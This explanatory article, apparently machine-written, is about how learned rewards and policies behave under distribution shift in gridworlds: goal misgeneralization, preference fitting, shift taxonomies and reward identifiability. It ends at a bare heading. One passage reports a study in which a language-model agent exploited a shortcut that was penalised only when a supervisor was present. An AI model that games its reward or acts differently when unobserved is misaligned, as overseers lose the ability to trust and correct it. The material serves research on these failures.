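# Robustness of Learned Preferences Under Distribution Shift in Gridworlds

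## Gridworlds, rewards and preference learning

A machine learning system can learn what people want from their choices, their example behaviour or the scores they give. Its builders may then use it in a setting that differs from the one where they gathered this feedback. A learned preference is robust to such a change, called distribution shift, if it still leads to the behaviour people want. Researchers often study this in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds of square cells where an agent, the program that acts, moves one cell at a time. Most of the work uses reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward.

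### One tile in one corner

In a simple example, an agent moves on a five-by-five grid with no inner walls. It starts in the bottom-left cell, and in every training episode a goal tile lies in the top-right cell. The rewards follow the scheme that *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used for a suite of small safety tests. The agent gets −1 for every step and +50 for entering the goal tile, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or after 100 steps. After training, it walks four cells up and four cells right and collects 50 − 8 = 42, the highest possible total.

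Now the designer moves the tile to the bottom-right cell, only four steps away, which raises the best possible score to 46. But the agent may still walk up the left side and along the top to the empty corner, then push against the edge until time runs out, for a score of −100. It crosses the grid as efficiently as before, but "go to the tile" and "go to the top-right corner" earned the same reward throughout training, so training favoured neither.

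Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this behaviour in larger, randomly generated mazes. They trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Moving the start instead of the goal can reveal a different fault, because an agent that has only memorised one route gets stuck when it starts elsewhere.

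### The parts of a decision process

Researchers describe a grid like this as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

| Term | Meaning | In the five-by-five grid |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the present moment that affects what happens next | The agent's cell and the tile's cell |
| Action | A choice open to the agent | Up, down, left or right |
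| Transition | The rule that gives the next state, or the odds of each possible next state | The agent moves one cell, or stays put at the edge |
| Reward | A number for each step | −1 per step, plus 50 for entering the tile |
| Return | The sum of rewards over an episode | 42 on a shortest route to the corner |
| Discount | A factor, written γ, that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay | With γ = 0.9, the same route is worth about 18.2 |
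| Policy | The rule by which the agent chooses its actions | For example: up to the top row, then right |

The state must include both the agent's position and the tile's, which explains much of what goes wrong under distribution shift. On a grid of 25 cells, this gives 25 × 25 = 625 combinations. If the tile never moves, training can visit at most 25 of them. The policy's behavior in the other 600 depends on how the learning method generalizes from the states visited in training.

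Transitions can be random. In one of the grids that Leike and colleagues built, the agent must cross a cell that has a 50% chance of halting it for the rest of the episode.

With a discount factor γ, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so an early reward counts for more than a late one. Leike and colleagues left discounting out of their environments and relied on the reward of −1 per step to encourage speed. Without discounting or the per-step reward, an agent that wandered for ninety steps before entering the tile would score as well as one that went straight there.

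A return is hard to interpret without knowing the best return possible in that layout. For example, 42 is the best possible return when the tile is in the top-right corner, but not when it is in the bottom-right. Each layout, with its walls, objects and starting cell, is called a level. Regret is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's actual return, so the agent that went to the empty corner has a regret of 46 − (−100) = 146.

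### Three sources of a learned reward

So far the designer has written the reward by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how to do that. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The alternative is to fit a function, called the learned reward or reward model, to human feedback and use it in place of the true reward, which scores behaviour the way people want it scored.

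Comparisons are a common kind of feedback. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The method suits tasks that people can recognise when done well but could not perform themselves. It also takes little human time. An average answer took three to five seconds, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

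A person can also demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning then infers a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. Usually a large set of reward functions meets this condition, a problem that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. In the corner grid, a thousand flawless walks to the top right would fit a reward for the tile and a reward for the corner equally well.

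Direct reward labels are numbers that a person assigns to behaviour. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) define them as ratings from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour. They train the reward model to minimise the mean squared difference between each rating and the sum of the predicted rewards over that stretch. Ratings indicate how much better a person considers one behaviour than another, which a simple choice between the two does not. Many researchers still prefer comparisons because they assume people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones.

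*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026) compares demonstrations with comparisons as feedback in gridworlds, assuming a teacher who makes no errors. With a budget of five queries, demonstrations ruled out more candidate rewards, because one demonstration implies that the chosen action at each state visited was at least as good as every alternative, while one comparison yields a single inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more. They can rank any two stretches of behaviour, including two bad ones or two that start in different cells, whereas demonstrations only compare the best behaviour with alternatives from the same start. Even unlimited feedback from a single layout may leave the reward ambiguous.

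### From comparisons to a reward

To turn choices into numbers, researchers need a rule that links rewards to the chance of each choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let A and B be two segments of behaviour, and let R(A) and R(B) be the learned reward summed over each. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Only the difference R(A) − R(B) affects the result. Christiano and colleagues compare this difference to the gap between two players' Elo ratings in chess, which estimates the chance that one beats the other.

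Suppose the current learned reward gives 2 for stepping onto the tile and 0 for any other step. Segments A and B are each three steps long, but only A reaches the tile, on its last step. Then R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 0, and the probability that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or about 0.88.

Fitting the reward means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. The standard penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if they pick B, in which case the fit shifts the reward to make B more likely. Raising the tile's reward from 2 to 4 would raise the probability of A to 0.98, so the size of a learned reward reflects how consistently people chose as well as what they chose. People also make mistakes, even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed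 a 10% chance that an answer is random, which lowers the probability of A in this example from 0.88 to 0.84.

The fitting step sits inside a loop, which McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, break into four phases:

1. Collect behaviour. The current policy, random at first, acts in the environment, and the program stores segments without any reward attached.
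2. Ask for comparisons. A judge sees pairs of segments and picks the better of each pair, or calls them equal.
3. Fit the reward to all the comparisons gathered so far.
4. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the learned reward, then return to the first phase.

The judge in a gridworld experiment is often another program. McKinney and colleagues, for instance, used the Bradley–Terry formula to compute choice probabilities from the true reward, then sampled the answers from those probabilities. This method produces thousands of comparisons with almost no effort and guarantees that the answers match the formula's assumptions exactly.

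Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones, rather than by its summed reward. In their example, two segments each take two steps with a reward of −1 per step. Both sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But one segment follows an optimal route and the other has a regret of 4, and most people would presumably choose the optimal one. Applying the same formula to regret gives that choice a probability of about 0.98. If Knox and colleagues are right, the standard fitting procedure recovers something closer to how good a move is in a particular position than to a reward. That quantity depends on where the walls are as well as on what people want, which is a reason for care when the layout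 changes.

The policy in the loop also determines which segments the judge sees. As the policy in the corner grid improves, more of the clips show the agent approaching the top right. More rounds of the loop will not help to separate the tile from the corner as long as the tile stays in the same place.

### A learned reward and an apparent goal

The loop produces a reward function and a separate policy. The learned reward function is explicit, so researchers can compute its value for any state, including states no agent has visited. A policy outputs only actions, so an observer has to infer its goal from its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues call the reward that a policy appears to optimise its behavioural objective, to distinguish it from the intended objective.

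*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that Langosco's group had trained on mazes with the cheese in the top-right region. In some test mazes the agent went to the top-right corner, and in others it went to the cheese. Saying that the agent wants the corner therefore describes much of its behaviour but predicts it poorly in some mazes.

A policy can fail even when the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained their mouse on the correct reward rather than a learned one, and it still ran to the corner. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to shape the policy during training, but the trained policy then acts without using it. In the five-by-five grid, the reward function would correctly give +50 at the tile's new position, but the agent never goes there, and nothing at test time corrects its behavior.

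The opposite case, in which the agent behaves well but the reward model is wrong, is harder to notice. McKinney and colleagues used a grid of two rooms joined by a small doorway, with a true reward for staying in the inside room. The agent trained alongside the reward model mostly stayed inside, so the judge compared few segments from the outside room. With so little data from that room, the reward model sometimes assigned its cells values that were too high. Watching the agent would not have exposed these errors because it did not visit those cells, but a new agent trained on the same reward could well reach them.

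A single gap in the training data can affect both the reward model and the policy. If the tile is always in the corner, the reward model may learn to assign high reward to the corner, and the policy may learn to go there. But a good test result for one is not evidence about the other, so a careful study tests them separately.

### Why study this in a grid

The designer of a gridworld can write down the true reward and check a learned reward against it, which is impossible in most applications. Leike and colleagues gave each of their environments a hidden "performance function", which scores what the designer actually wants, alongside the reward that the agent receives. The two are the same in some environments and deliberately different in others. Each performance function is made for its own environment, though, and may not carry over to another version of the same problem.

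Grids are also small enough to solve exactly. In the corner grid, a short backward calculation gives the best return from every cell. It is 49 from a cell next to the tile and falls by one with each extra step, to 42 at the start. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used a graph algorithm to find the exact best return in each of their maze levels. When the best return is known, a low score can't be blamed on a hard or impossible level.

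The same group evaluated trained policies on 122 levels that had the same walls and starting cell and differed only in where the cheese lay. Colouring each cell by the return earned with the cheese there gives a map of where the policy still works. Few realistic environments allow one feature to be changed in isolation, because several things tend to shift together.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that researchers have mostly discovered reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) after the fact and in systems too expensive or closed to retrain. They converted the grids of Leike and colleagues into text and gave them to four language models from 2025, without explaining the rewards or the purpose. In one grid, the agent is penalized for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the designer wants it to always avoid the shortcut.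 GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward in this grid and 13.4 on the hidden one.

Even an exact score can mislead about why a model behaved as it did. In the grid with the halting cell, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 41 on the hidden measure, roughly the maximum, but Çağatan and Zhao read through its steps and found that it had mistaken the halting cell for an item to collect. The score alone would suggest that the model accepts being switched off.

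## Deciding what changes between training and test

Besides moving the tile in the five-by-five grid, the tester could move the starting cell, distort what the agent sees, make the floor slippery or change the tile's reward. An agent that copes with one of these changes may fail under another, so readers learn little from "robust to distribution shift" unless the tester also specifies the shift.

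Researchers do not agree on what "distribution shift" covers. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews definitions that compare whole trajectories, the states an agent visits, or an old dataset with new data. Differences in any of these are effects that can have quite different causes, so Wibowo and colleagues classify a shift by what changed and when.

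### Five things that can change

They break one step of interaction into five parts, each with its own rule:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the state, o is what the agent observes, a is its action, s′ is the next state and r is the reward. The bar means "given". Any of the five can change while the others stay the same. In the corner grid, for example:

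- Initial state: the tile starts in the bottom-right cell instead of the top-right.
- Observation mechanism: a faulty sensor reports the tile one cell to the left of where it is.
- Policy implementation: engineers store the trained network with less numerical precision, and some close choices between actions flip.
- Transition dynamics: the floor becomes slippery, and one move in five fails.
- Reward mechanism: entering the tile earns 5 instead of 50.

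Under this scheme, a shift occurs only if one of the rules changes. Suppose obstacles move one cell per step in both training and testing. The agent faces a new arrangement at each step, but there is no shift. If the obstacles move two cells per step in testing, the dynamics have shifted.

Two changes can also mask each other. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left in 70% of episodes, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left in only 30% of episodes, but the camera is mirrored. The first image shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so logs of those images would look the same. An engineer who has only the logs may miss changes that the tester who made them knows about.

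The label also depends on what the tester counts as part of the state. Wibowo and colleagues treat the walls of a maze as part of the initial state, because they are fixed when the episode begins. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) treats mazes with different walls as having different dynamics, because a wall changes where a move leads. Both choices are reasonable, so a report needs to describe the change as well as its category.

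### Before use or during use

A tester can train an agent, stop its learning and then put it in new conditions, which researchers usually discuss as out-of-distribution generalisation. Conditions can also change during use, while the agent is still learning, which researchers usually discuss as non-stationarity. Some tests combine the two.

What to measure depends on whether the agent is still learning when conditions change. If it has stopped learning, the most important measure is its score under the new conditions. If it is still learning, how far its performance falls and how long it takes to recover also matter. A quick recovery is less valuable when the agent's first mistake can cause the harm.

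### The same algorithms under five shifts

Wibowo and colleagues found no earlier study that had changed each of the five components in one environment during learning, so they ran one. Their grid had 30 × 30 cells, ten obstacles and one target, and the agent saw only the area around itself. They trained three standard algorithms: DQN, which learns the value of each action from stored experience, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy from fresh experience. After 250 episodes they changed one component and let training continue for another 150. The table gives the adaptation score (1 is best), averaged over five runs.

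| Component | Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | The agent's view shifts by one cell along both axes | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | The program rounds the numbers that decide between actions | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Dynamics | The obstacles, until now still, move one cell per step | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
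| Reward | Rewards for a move, an obstacle and the target go from −0.0001, −10 and +10 to −0.1, −1 and +1 | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

The score combines performance after the change with the speed of recovery:

score = √(F × E) / [1 + (T / H) × (1 − G) × (1 − E)]

E is the final success rate. F is the average success rate after the change, adjusted partway towards the average before it. T is the recovery time, H is the number of episodes after the change (150 here), and G is the improvement from the lowest point to the end. For PPO with moving obstacles, the averages were F = 0.568, E = 0.404, T = 83.6 and G = 0.112. These give a numerator of 0.48 and a denominator of 1.29, for a score of about 0.37. The table shows 0.386 because it averages the scores of the separate runs.

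No algorithm did best under every change. DQN came first by a wide margin when only the obstacles moved but last when only the start moved, so its ranking depends on which change a tester chooses. The results also varied a lot between runs, and several of the differences between algorithms are small by comparison. The gap of 0.45 between DQN and PPO under moving obstacles is more reliable than the gap of 0.04 between PPO and A2C under rounding.

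An agent whose performance dropped counted as recovered only when it reached a 90% success rate. PPO averaged about 73% before the change and A2C about 81%, so both had to exceed their earlier performance to count as recovered. The success rates are moving averages over 50 episodes, so the first episode after a change can shift them by at most 0.02. Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate drop separately, and it never exceeds 0.02. The experiment is therefore informative about adaptation but provides almost no evidence of how an agent that has stopped learning would perform after a change.

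For that case, Wibowo and colleagues turned to published results from more realistic simulators, where the ranking of methods also changed. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, the image-based method PIE-G succeeded about 86% of the time in training, 60% under the harder colour changes and 16% under the harder camera changes. The corresponding rates for SGQN were about 89%, 32% and 51%. They also classified the experiments in eleven selected studies of robustness and adaptation, and none had changed the observation mechanism or the policy implementation.

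### A change in the world or in what people want

The change in the table's reward row alters the balance of incentives but keeps the same target. Ten moves now cancel the reward for reaching the target, where before it would have taken 100,000. A change in the user's preferences, such as no longer wanting the agent to go to the target at all, is a different problem.

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference between "virtual drift" and "real drift" with a robot that earns a reward for touching a certain object. In virtual drift, a new object appears that the robot should not touch. The robot has to learn to avoid it, but what it learned about the original object still holds. In real drift, touching the original object now brings a punishment, so what the robot learned about it is wrong.

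A learned reward can remain useful when the environment changes, even if nobody updates it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes learning a reward in one gridworld and optimising it in another. The second grid had extra barriers and "sticky" cells, where any action left the agent in place with probability 0.8. The learned reward still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while rewards from some competing methods transferred badly.

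*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of methods, a reward inferred under one set of dynamics may have different optimal policies from the true reward under another, even when the two sets are very similar. A small change in the discount factor can have the same effect. Guarantees of transfer need extra conditions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give one guarantee for transfer to any dynamics, which requires demonstrations from at least two sufficiently different environments, and another for small changes in dynamics after learning from only one environment.

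Villin and colleagues measured how much the variety of training environments matters. They generated random 20-state decision problems with the same reward but different dynamics. Each method received 100 demonstrations and was then tested on 1,000 unseen problems. Learning a reward from demonstrations in a single environment gave a worst-case loss of 18.2 on their scale, compared with 3.2 when the demonstrations were split equally among ten environments that all differed strongly from one another. Copying the demonstrator's behaviour from a single environment gave 15.1, slightly better than learning a reward there.

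New objects are another difficulty. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn rewards from people, warns that a learned reward may respond unpredictably to objects absent from its training. People still want the same things in this case, but the reward function has never scored a state containing those objects.

When people's wishes change, a perfectly learned reward becomes wrong. Suppose a grid contains a red tile and a blue tile, and the user, who has always preferred red, now prefers blue. The old reward favours red, so further training on it only makes the agent better at reaching the wrong tile. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt from their recent history, calls changes of this kind "the cleanest validity test", because behaviour that was optimal before the switch can be misleading afterwards.

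If what the user wants changes between training and test, the old reward could still work as long as the change depends on something the reward takes as an input. For example, if a lamp in the grid shows which tile the user wants, and the training comparisons covered both settings of the lamp, the reward can score the tiles correctly for each setting. Otherwise the system needs new feedback.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) shows why the feedback must come after the agent acts. In its example, an assistant learns that Kate likes Coke. It brings her Coke when she is sleepy, and she says she prefers tea then. Later her taste shifts to coffee. The assistant has no reason to ask first, because its memory contains a clear answer. The paper proves that if such an agent never uses feedback after acting, it makes mistakes in proportion to the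 number of requests. If it updates after the first mistake following each change, it makes about one mistake per change, or about three in 1,000 requests with three changes.

The proof assumes that the correction reveals the right action. Feedback in a gridworld is often a choice between two clips, which gives much less information, so recovery would probably take longer. Training a reward model on new feedback can also erase what it learned from the old, a problem called "catastrophic forgetting". *FLoRA* (2025) presents a way to adapt a reward model to new preferences while avoiding this problem.

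Sometimes the agent itself causes the change in preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a system that can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob would at first rate each showing at −100, but he rates it at +100 once he believes the theories. If the system shows them ten times and each showing is scored by Bob's view at the time, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. If every showing is scored by his original view, the total is −1,000.

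Keeping the original reward doesn't solve the problem. If Bob had already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, the fixed reward would favour showing him more of them, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". They compared eight ways to define the right objective when preferences change, and each one either encouraged unwanted influence or made the system too cautious to be useful. A gridworld tester can't settle which objective is right but does have to choose which version of the user's preferences to use for scoring.

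### Shifts that the agent causes itself

An agent can also end up in unfamiliar states when the environment and the user's wishes have not changed. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how this happens to a policy that copies demonstrations. A small error takes the agent to a state that the demonstrator rarely or never visited. The policy is less accurate there, so it makes more errors and drifts further from the demonstrated states.

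A small error rate matters more on longer tasks. A policy that errs on 1% of its moves completes the eight-step walk in the corner grid without error 92% of the time, but it completes a 100-step walk without error only 37% of the time. These figures assume that an early error does not make later ones more likely, but it usually does.

Accuracy on held-out demonstrations can miss the problem. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) discusses policies that take their own previous actions as an input. These often do well on held-out demonstrations, then fail when they have to act. In the corner grid, which is an extreme case, the demonstrator moves up four times and then right four times. A policy that always repeats the previous move would match six of the seven moves after the first, but when left to act it would never turn right. Spencer and colleagues show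 that for a broad class of problems a simulator can reduce this kind of failure without more demonstrations, and a gridworld is already a simulator.

A similar problem arises with learned rewards when an agent reaches states that few comparisons covered, such as the outside room in McKinney et al.'s gridworld.

Because none of the five rules has changed, Wibowo and colleagues do not count any of this as a distribution shift, though others do. Either way, a tester also needs to run the agent on unchanged levels. Otherwise, a failure that would have happened anyway may look like an effect of the change.

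### Lava world, an early test

Leike and colleagues' 2017 suite included a test of distribution shift called "lava world", in which the agent has to cross a bridge between areas of lava to reach a goal. The agent trained on a single layout. In the test layouts, the bridge was randomly shifted one cell up or down. The rewards for steps and for the goal were the same as in the corner grid. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, add that stepping into lava brings a negative reward and ends the episode.

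A2C and Rainbow, an extension of DQN, each trained for a million steps with 20 random seeds. The worst quarter of the runs was dropped because A2C was unstable. Even so, the average return in the test layouts was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents walked straight into the lava. Others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, which loses 100 points. The average doesn't show how many agents failed in each way, and neither failure looks like skilled pursuit of some other goal.

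The test was deliberately harsh, because the agent trained on only one layout and nothing in training indicated that the bridge could move. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent trained on many versions would not need to generalise very far. They describe two kinds of solution. An agent could watch where the lava is and react to it, or it could take the route that stayed furthest from the lava in training, so that a small change does no harm. The second works even when the agent cannot see the change in time.

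Lava world tests the trained policy only, because the agents learned from the true reward, which remained correct in the new layouts.

### Levels that can reveal a wrong goal

The categories so far describe how a test differs from training, but not whether it can expose a wrong goal. In the corner grid, moving the start and moving the tile both change the initial state, but if only the start moves, an agent that wants the corner still ends up on the tile.

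Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this distinction precise. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal, which favours nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Let V(π, θ) be the expected true return of policy π in level θ, and let Ṽ(π, θ) be its expected return under the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one:

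argmax Ṽ(π, θ) ⊆ argmax V(π, θ)

Training in such a level can never penalise an agent for pursuing the proxy goal as well as possible. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal loses more than C of true return. In symbols, some π in argmax Ṽ(π, θ) has

V(π, θ) < max V(π′, θ) − C

where the maximum is over all policies π′.

A proxy goal might reward only the first visit to the top-right corner, with more reward for an earlier visit. When the tile is in that corner, the fastest route to the corner is also the fastest route to the tile, so the level is non-distinguishing. When the tile is in the bottom-right cell, an agent can walk to the corner and stay there, with a regret of 146. The level is therefore C-distinguishing for any C below 146. But another agent might reach the corner just as quickly, then walk down to the tile and score 50 − 12 = 38, with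 a regret of only 8. Both agents get the same proxy reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore call such levels "possibly" distinguishing, and one good score in such a level does not prove that the agent has the right goal.

In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, where 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. The remaining levels are non-distinguishing. A level counts as C-distinguishing if an agent pursuing the proxy goal can lose more than C in reward there. If C is above zero, some levels may fit neither definition, because pursuing the proxy goal can lose some reward but never more than C. The shift is dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent has little chance in training to learn the difference between the two goals but needs to know it in almost every deployment level.

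Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments on this pattern. In the first, the cheese is in a corner. In the second, the cheese lies on a dish in training and apart from it in testing, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, a mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. Test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it needs. The researchers varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, to find out when ordinary training fails and whether training on the levels with the highest regret helps.

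When α is small, a training set may contain no distinguishing levels. If α is 0.0001 and training uses 10,000 randomly drawn levels, the expected number of distinguishing levels is one, and there is a 37% chance of drawing none.

The definitions do not require the designer to know the proxy goal in advance, but the proposed remedy assumes that the designer can train in distinguishing levels once they appear and that the reward is correct in those levels. The second assumption is doubtful for a learned reward. If distinguishing levels are also rare in the feedback, the reward model may be least reliable where its accuracy matters most. It therefore makes sense to calculate α separately for the levels the agent trained in and the levels the judge saw.

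### What a test report should state

Wibowo and colleagues recommend reporting the timing of the change, the component, the exact settings, a comparison without the shift and the variation between runs. A test of learned preferences needs a few more entries. A short specification would give:

1. What the state includes, such as the agent's cell and the tile's cell.
2. Which component changes, with the settings before and after. For example, the tile starts in the top-right cell in training and in any of the other 23 free cells in testing.
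3. When the change happens, and whether the agent or the reward model continues to learn afterwards.
4. Whether people's preferences change, and which version of them scores the test.
5. Whether the test examines the learned reward, the trained policy or both.
6. The suspected proxy goal, with C, β and both values of α.
7. The same agent's results on unchanged levels, the number of independent runs and the spread between them.
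8. The range of changes tested, which is also the limit of any claim to robustness.

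## Working out what the preference data leave open

After specifying the shift, a tester also needs to know which rewards the training data can distinguish. In the corner grid, the data could not distinguish a reward for the tile from a reward for the corner. Researchers call a reward partially identifiable when other rewards would produce the same data, no matter how much is collected.

The ambiguity that preference data leave about the reward is often harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare the ambiguity left by a data source with how precisely the user needs to know the reward. If all the rewards that fit the data have the same best policies, it doesn't matter which one the learner picks. But which policies are best depends on the environment, so two rewards can have the same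 best policies in the training layout and different ones in the next.

### Two goals in a corridor

One example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, where the agent starts in cell 3 and the goal tile is always in cell 5. One candidate reward gives 1 for entering the tile. Another gives 1 for entering cell 5, whatever is there. Any segment that enters cell 5 scores 1 under both rewards, and any other segment scores 0 under both. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore gives each possible judgement the same probability under either reward, so even a million comparisons would not change the odds between them. Mixtures of the two, such as 0.3 for entering the tile plus 0.7 for entering cell 5, fit the data equally well.

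Suppose someone moves the tile to cell 1 and asks the judge to compare two segments. Segment A goes two cells left to the tile, and segment B goes two cells right to cell 5. If the reward is for reaching the tile, then R(A) = 1 and R(B) = 0, and the judge picks A with probability e / (e + 1) = 0.731. If the reward is for reaching cell 5, that probability is 0.269. Each time the judge picks A, the odds that the reward is for the tile are multiplied by 0.731 / 0.269, or about 2.72. Three such answers multiply the odds by about 20, so a learner that began with even odds would assign the tile a probability of 0.953.

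A judge who cares about the tile and errs as often as the formula predicts will give three answers in a row for the tile only 39% of the time. On average, it takes about 6.5 separating comparisons before the answers for the tile are three ahead.

Separating comparisons may also be rare. If they make up 1% of the data, the learner needs 300 comparisons on average to get three of them, and a set of 300 has a 42% chance of containing fewer than three. A designer who suspects the confusion can avoid this problem by moving the tile so that every comparison separates the two rewards. Nothing in the training data would alert a designer who does not suspect it, though a cautious planner could keep considering several candidate rewards.

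### Differences that do no harm

Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the best policy unchanged. But if the training method adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, as many do, the scale of the reward still affects how random the agent's behaviour is.

Potential shaping is a less obvious harmless change. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, with 0 for states where the episode has ended, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ to:

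R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the tile, with no discounting. On top of the original reward, the agent gains a point for each step towards the tile and loses one for each step away. From cell 3, every route that reaches the tile scores 3 instead of 1. A detour earns nothing extra because the points lost moving away cancel those gained coming back. In general, the potentials along a route cancel, leaving only −Φ(start), which is the same for all routes from that start. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies under any dynamics. Their proof assumes that the shaping term uses the state the agent actually reaches.

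Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the agent's behavior. Researchers usually compare segments of equal length, so the constant cancels and the comparisons contain no information about it. Suppose the learned reward for the five-by-five grid is 2 too high on every step, so that each step earns +1 instead of −1. Walking straight to the tile now scores 58, while wandering for 99 steps and entering the tile on the hundredth scores 150, so the agent learns to delay. If every episode had the same length, the constant would not matter.

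Skalse and colleagues worked out what various kinds of data leave open, even when the amount of data is unlimited. In the table, "noisy" means that the judge errs at the rate the Bradley–Terry formula gives.

| Unlimited data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole routes from the start | The same, plus steps that no route reaches, plus potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential |
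| Error-free comparisons of segments | Rewards for impossible steps and the scale, and in some environments more |
| Demonstrations from someone who usually picks better actions | Potential shaping, unreachable steps, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Demonstrations from someone who always picks a best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states visited |

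The corridor example is consistent with the result in the first row, which assumes that judges compare every segment the rules of the world allow. Nobody had collected segments with the tile in cell 1, so the corridor example does not meet that assumption.

Judges' mistakes can make comparisons more informative. If a judge errs more often on close calls, the error rate shows how far apart two segments are in reward, whereas error-free comparisons show only their order. Suppose a safe route gives a reward of 1, and a slippery shortcut gives either 0 or x with equal probability. Error-free comparisons of finished routes can show that x is more than 1, but not whether it is more than 2, as it must be for the shortcut to be the better choice. This benefit depends on the mistakes closely following the assumed formula, and real judges' mistakes may not.

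### A reward that fits only the old moves

Shaping becomes harmful when the learner ties it to actions instead of to the states they lead to. Suppose an agent starts in S, where moving left leads to A and moving right leads to B. In A or B it can only exit, which ends the episode. The true reward is 1 for exiting from B and 0 for every other action, with no discounting.

A learner that assigns rewards to pairs of state and action could arrive at these values:

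- S, left: 0
- A, exit: 0
- S, right: 5
- B, exit: −4

The route through A scores 0 and the route through B scores 5 − 4 = 1, as they should. If judges compare only whole routes, this reward fits their comparisons as well as the true one does.

Then the two moves swap, so that left leads to B and right leads to A.

| Route | True score | Learned score before the swap | Learned score after the swap |
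|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Through B | 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

A new agent that optimises the learned reward now goes to A, by a margin of 9 points. The learned values are the true reward plus shaping with a potential of 5 at B and 0 elsewhere. The learner attached the 5 points to moving right, which was equivalent to arriving at B before the shift. If it had attached them to arriving at B, they would have moved with B, and the route through B would still score 1.

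One-step comparisons would have exposed the error. A judge who goes by the true reward has no preference between moving left and right, since both earn 0, but the learned reward predicts that the judge will choose right with probability 0.993. Between the two exits, the judge would pick B with probability 0.731, but the learned reward predicts 0.018. Comparing whole routes hides both errors because they cancel.

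### Rewards that depend only on the state

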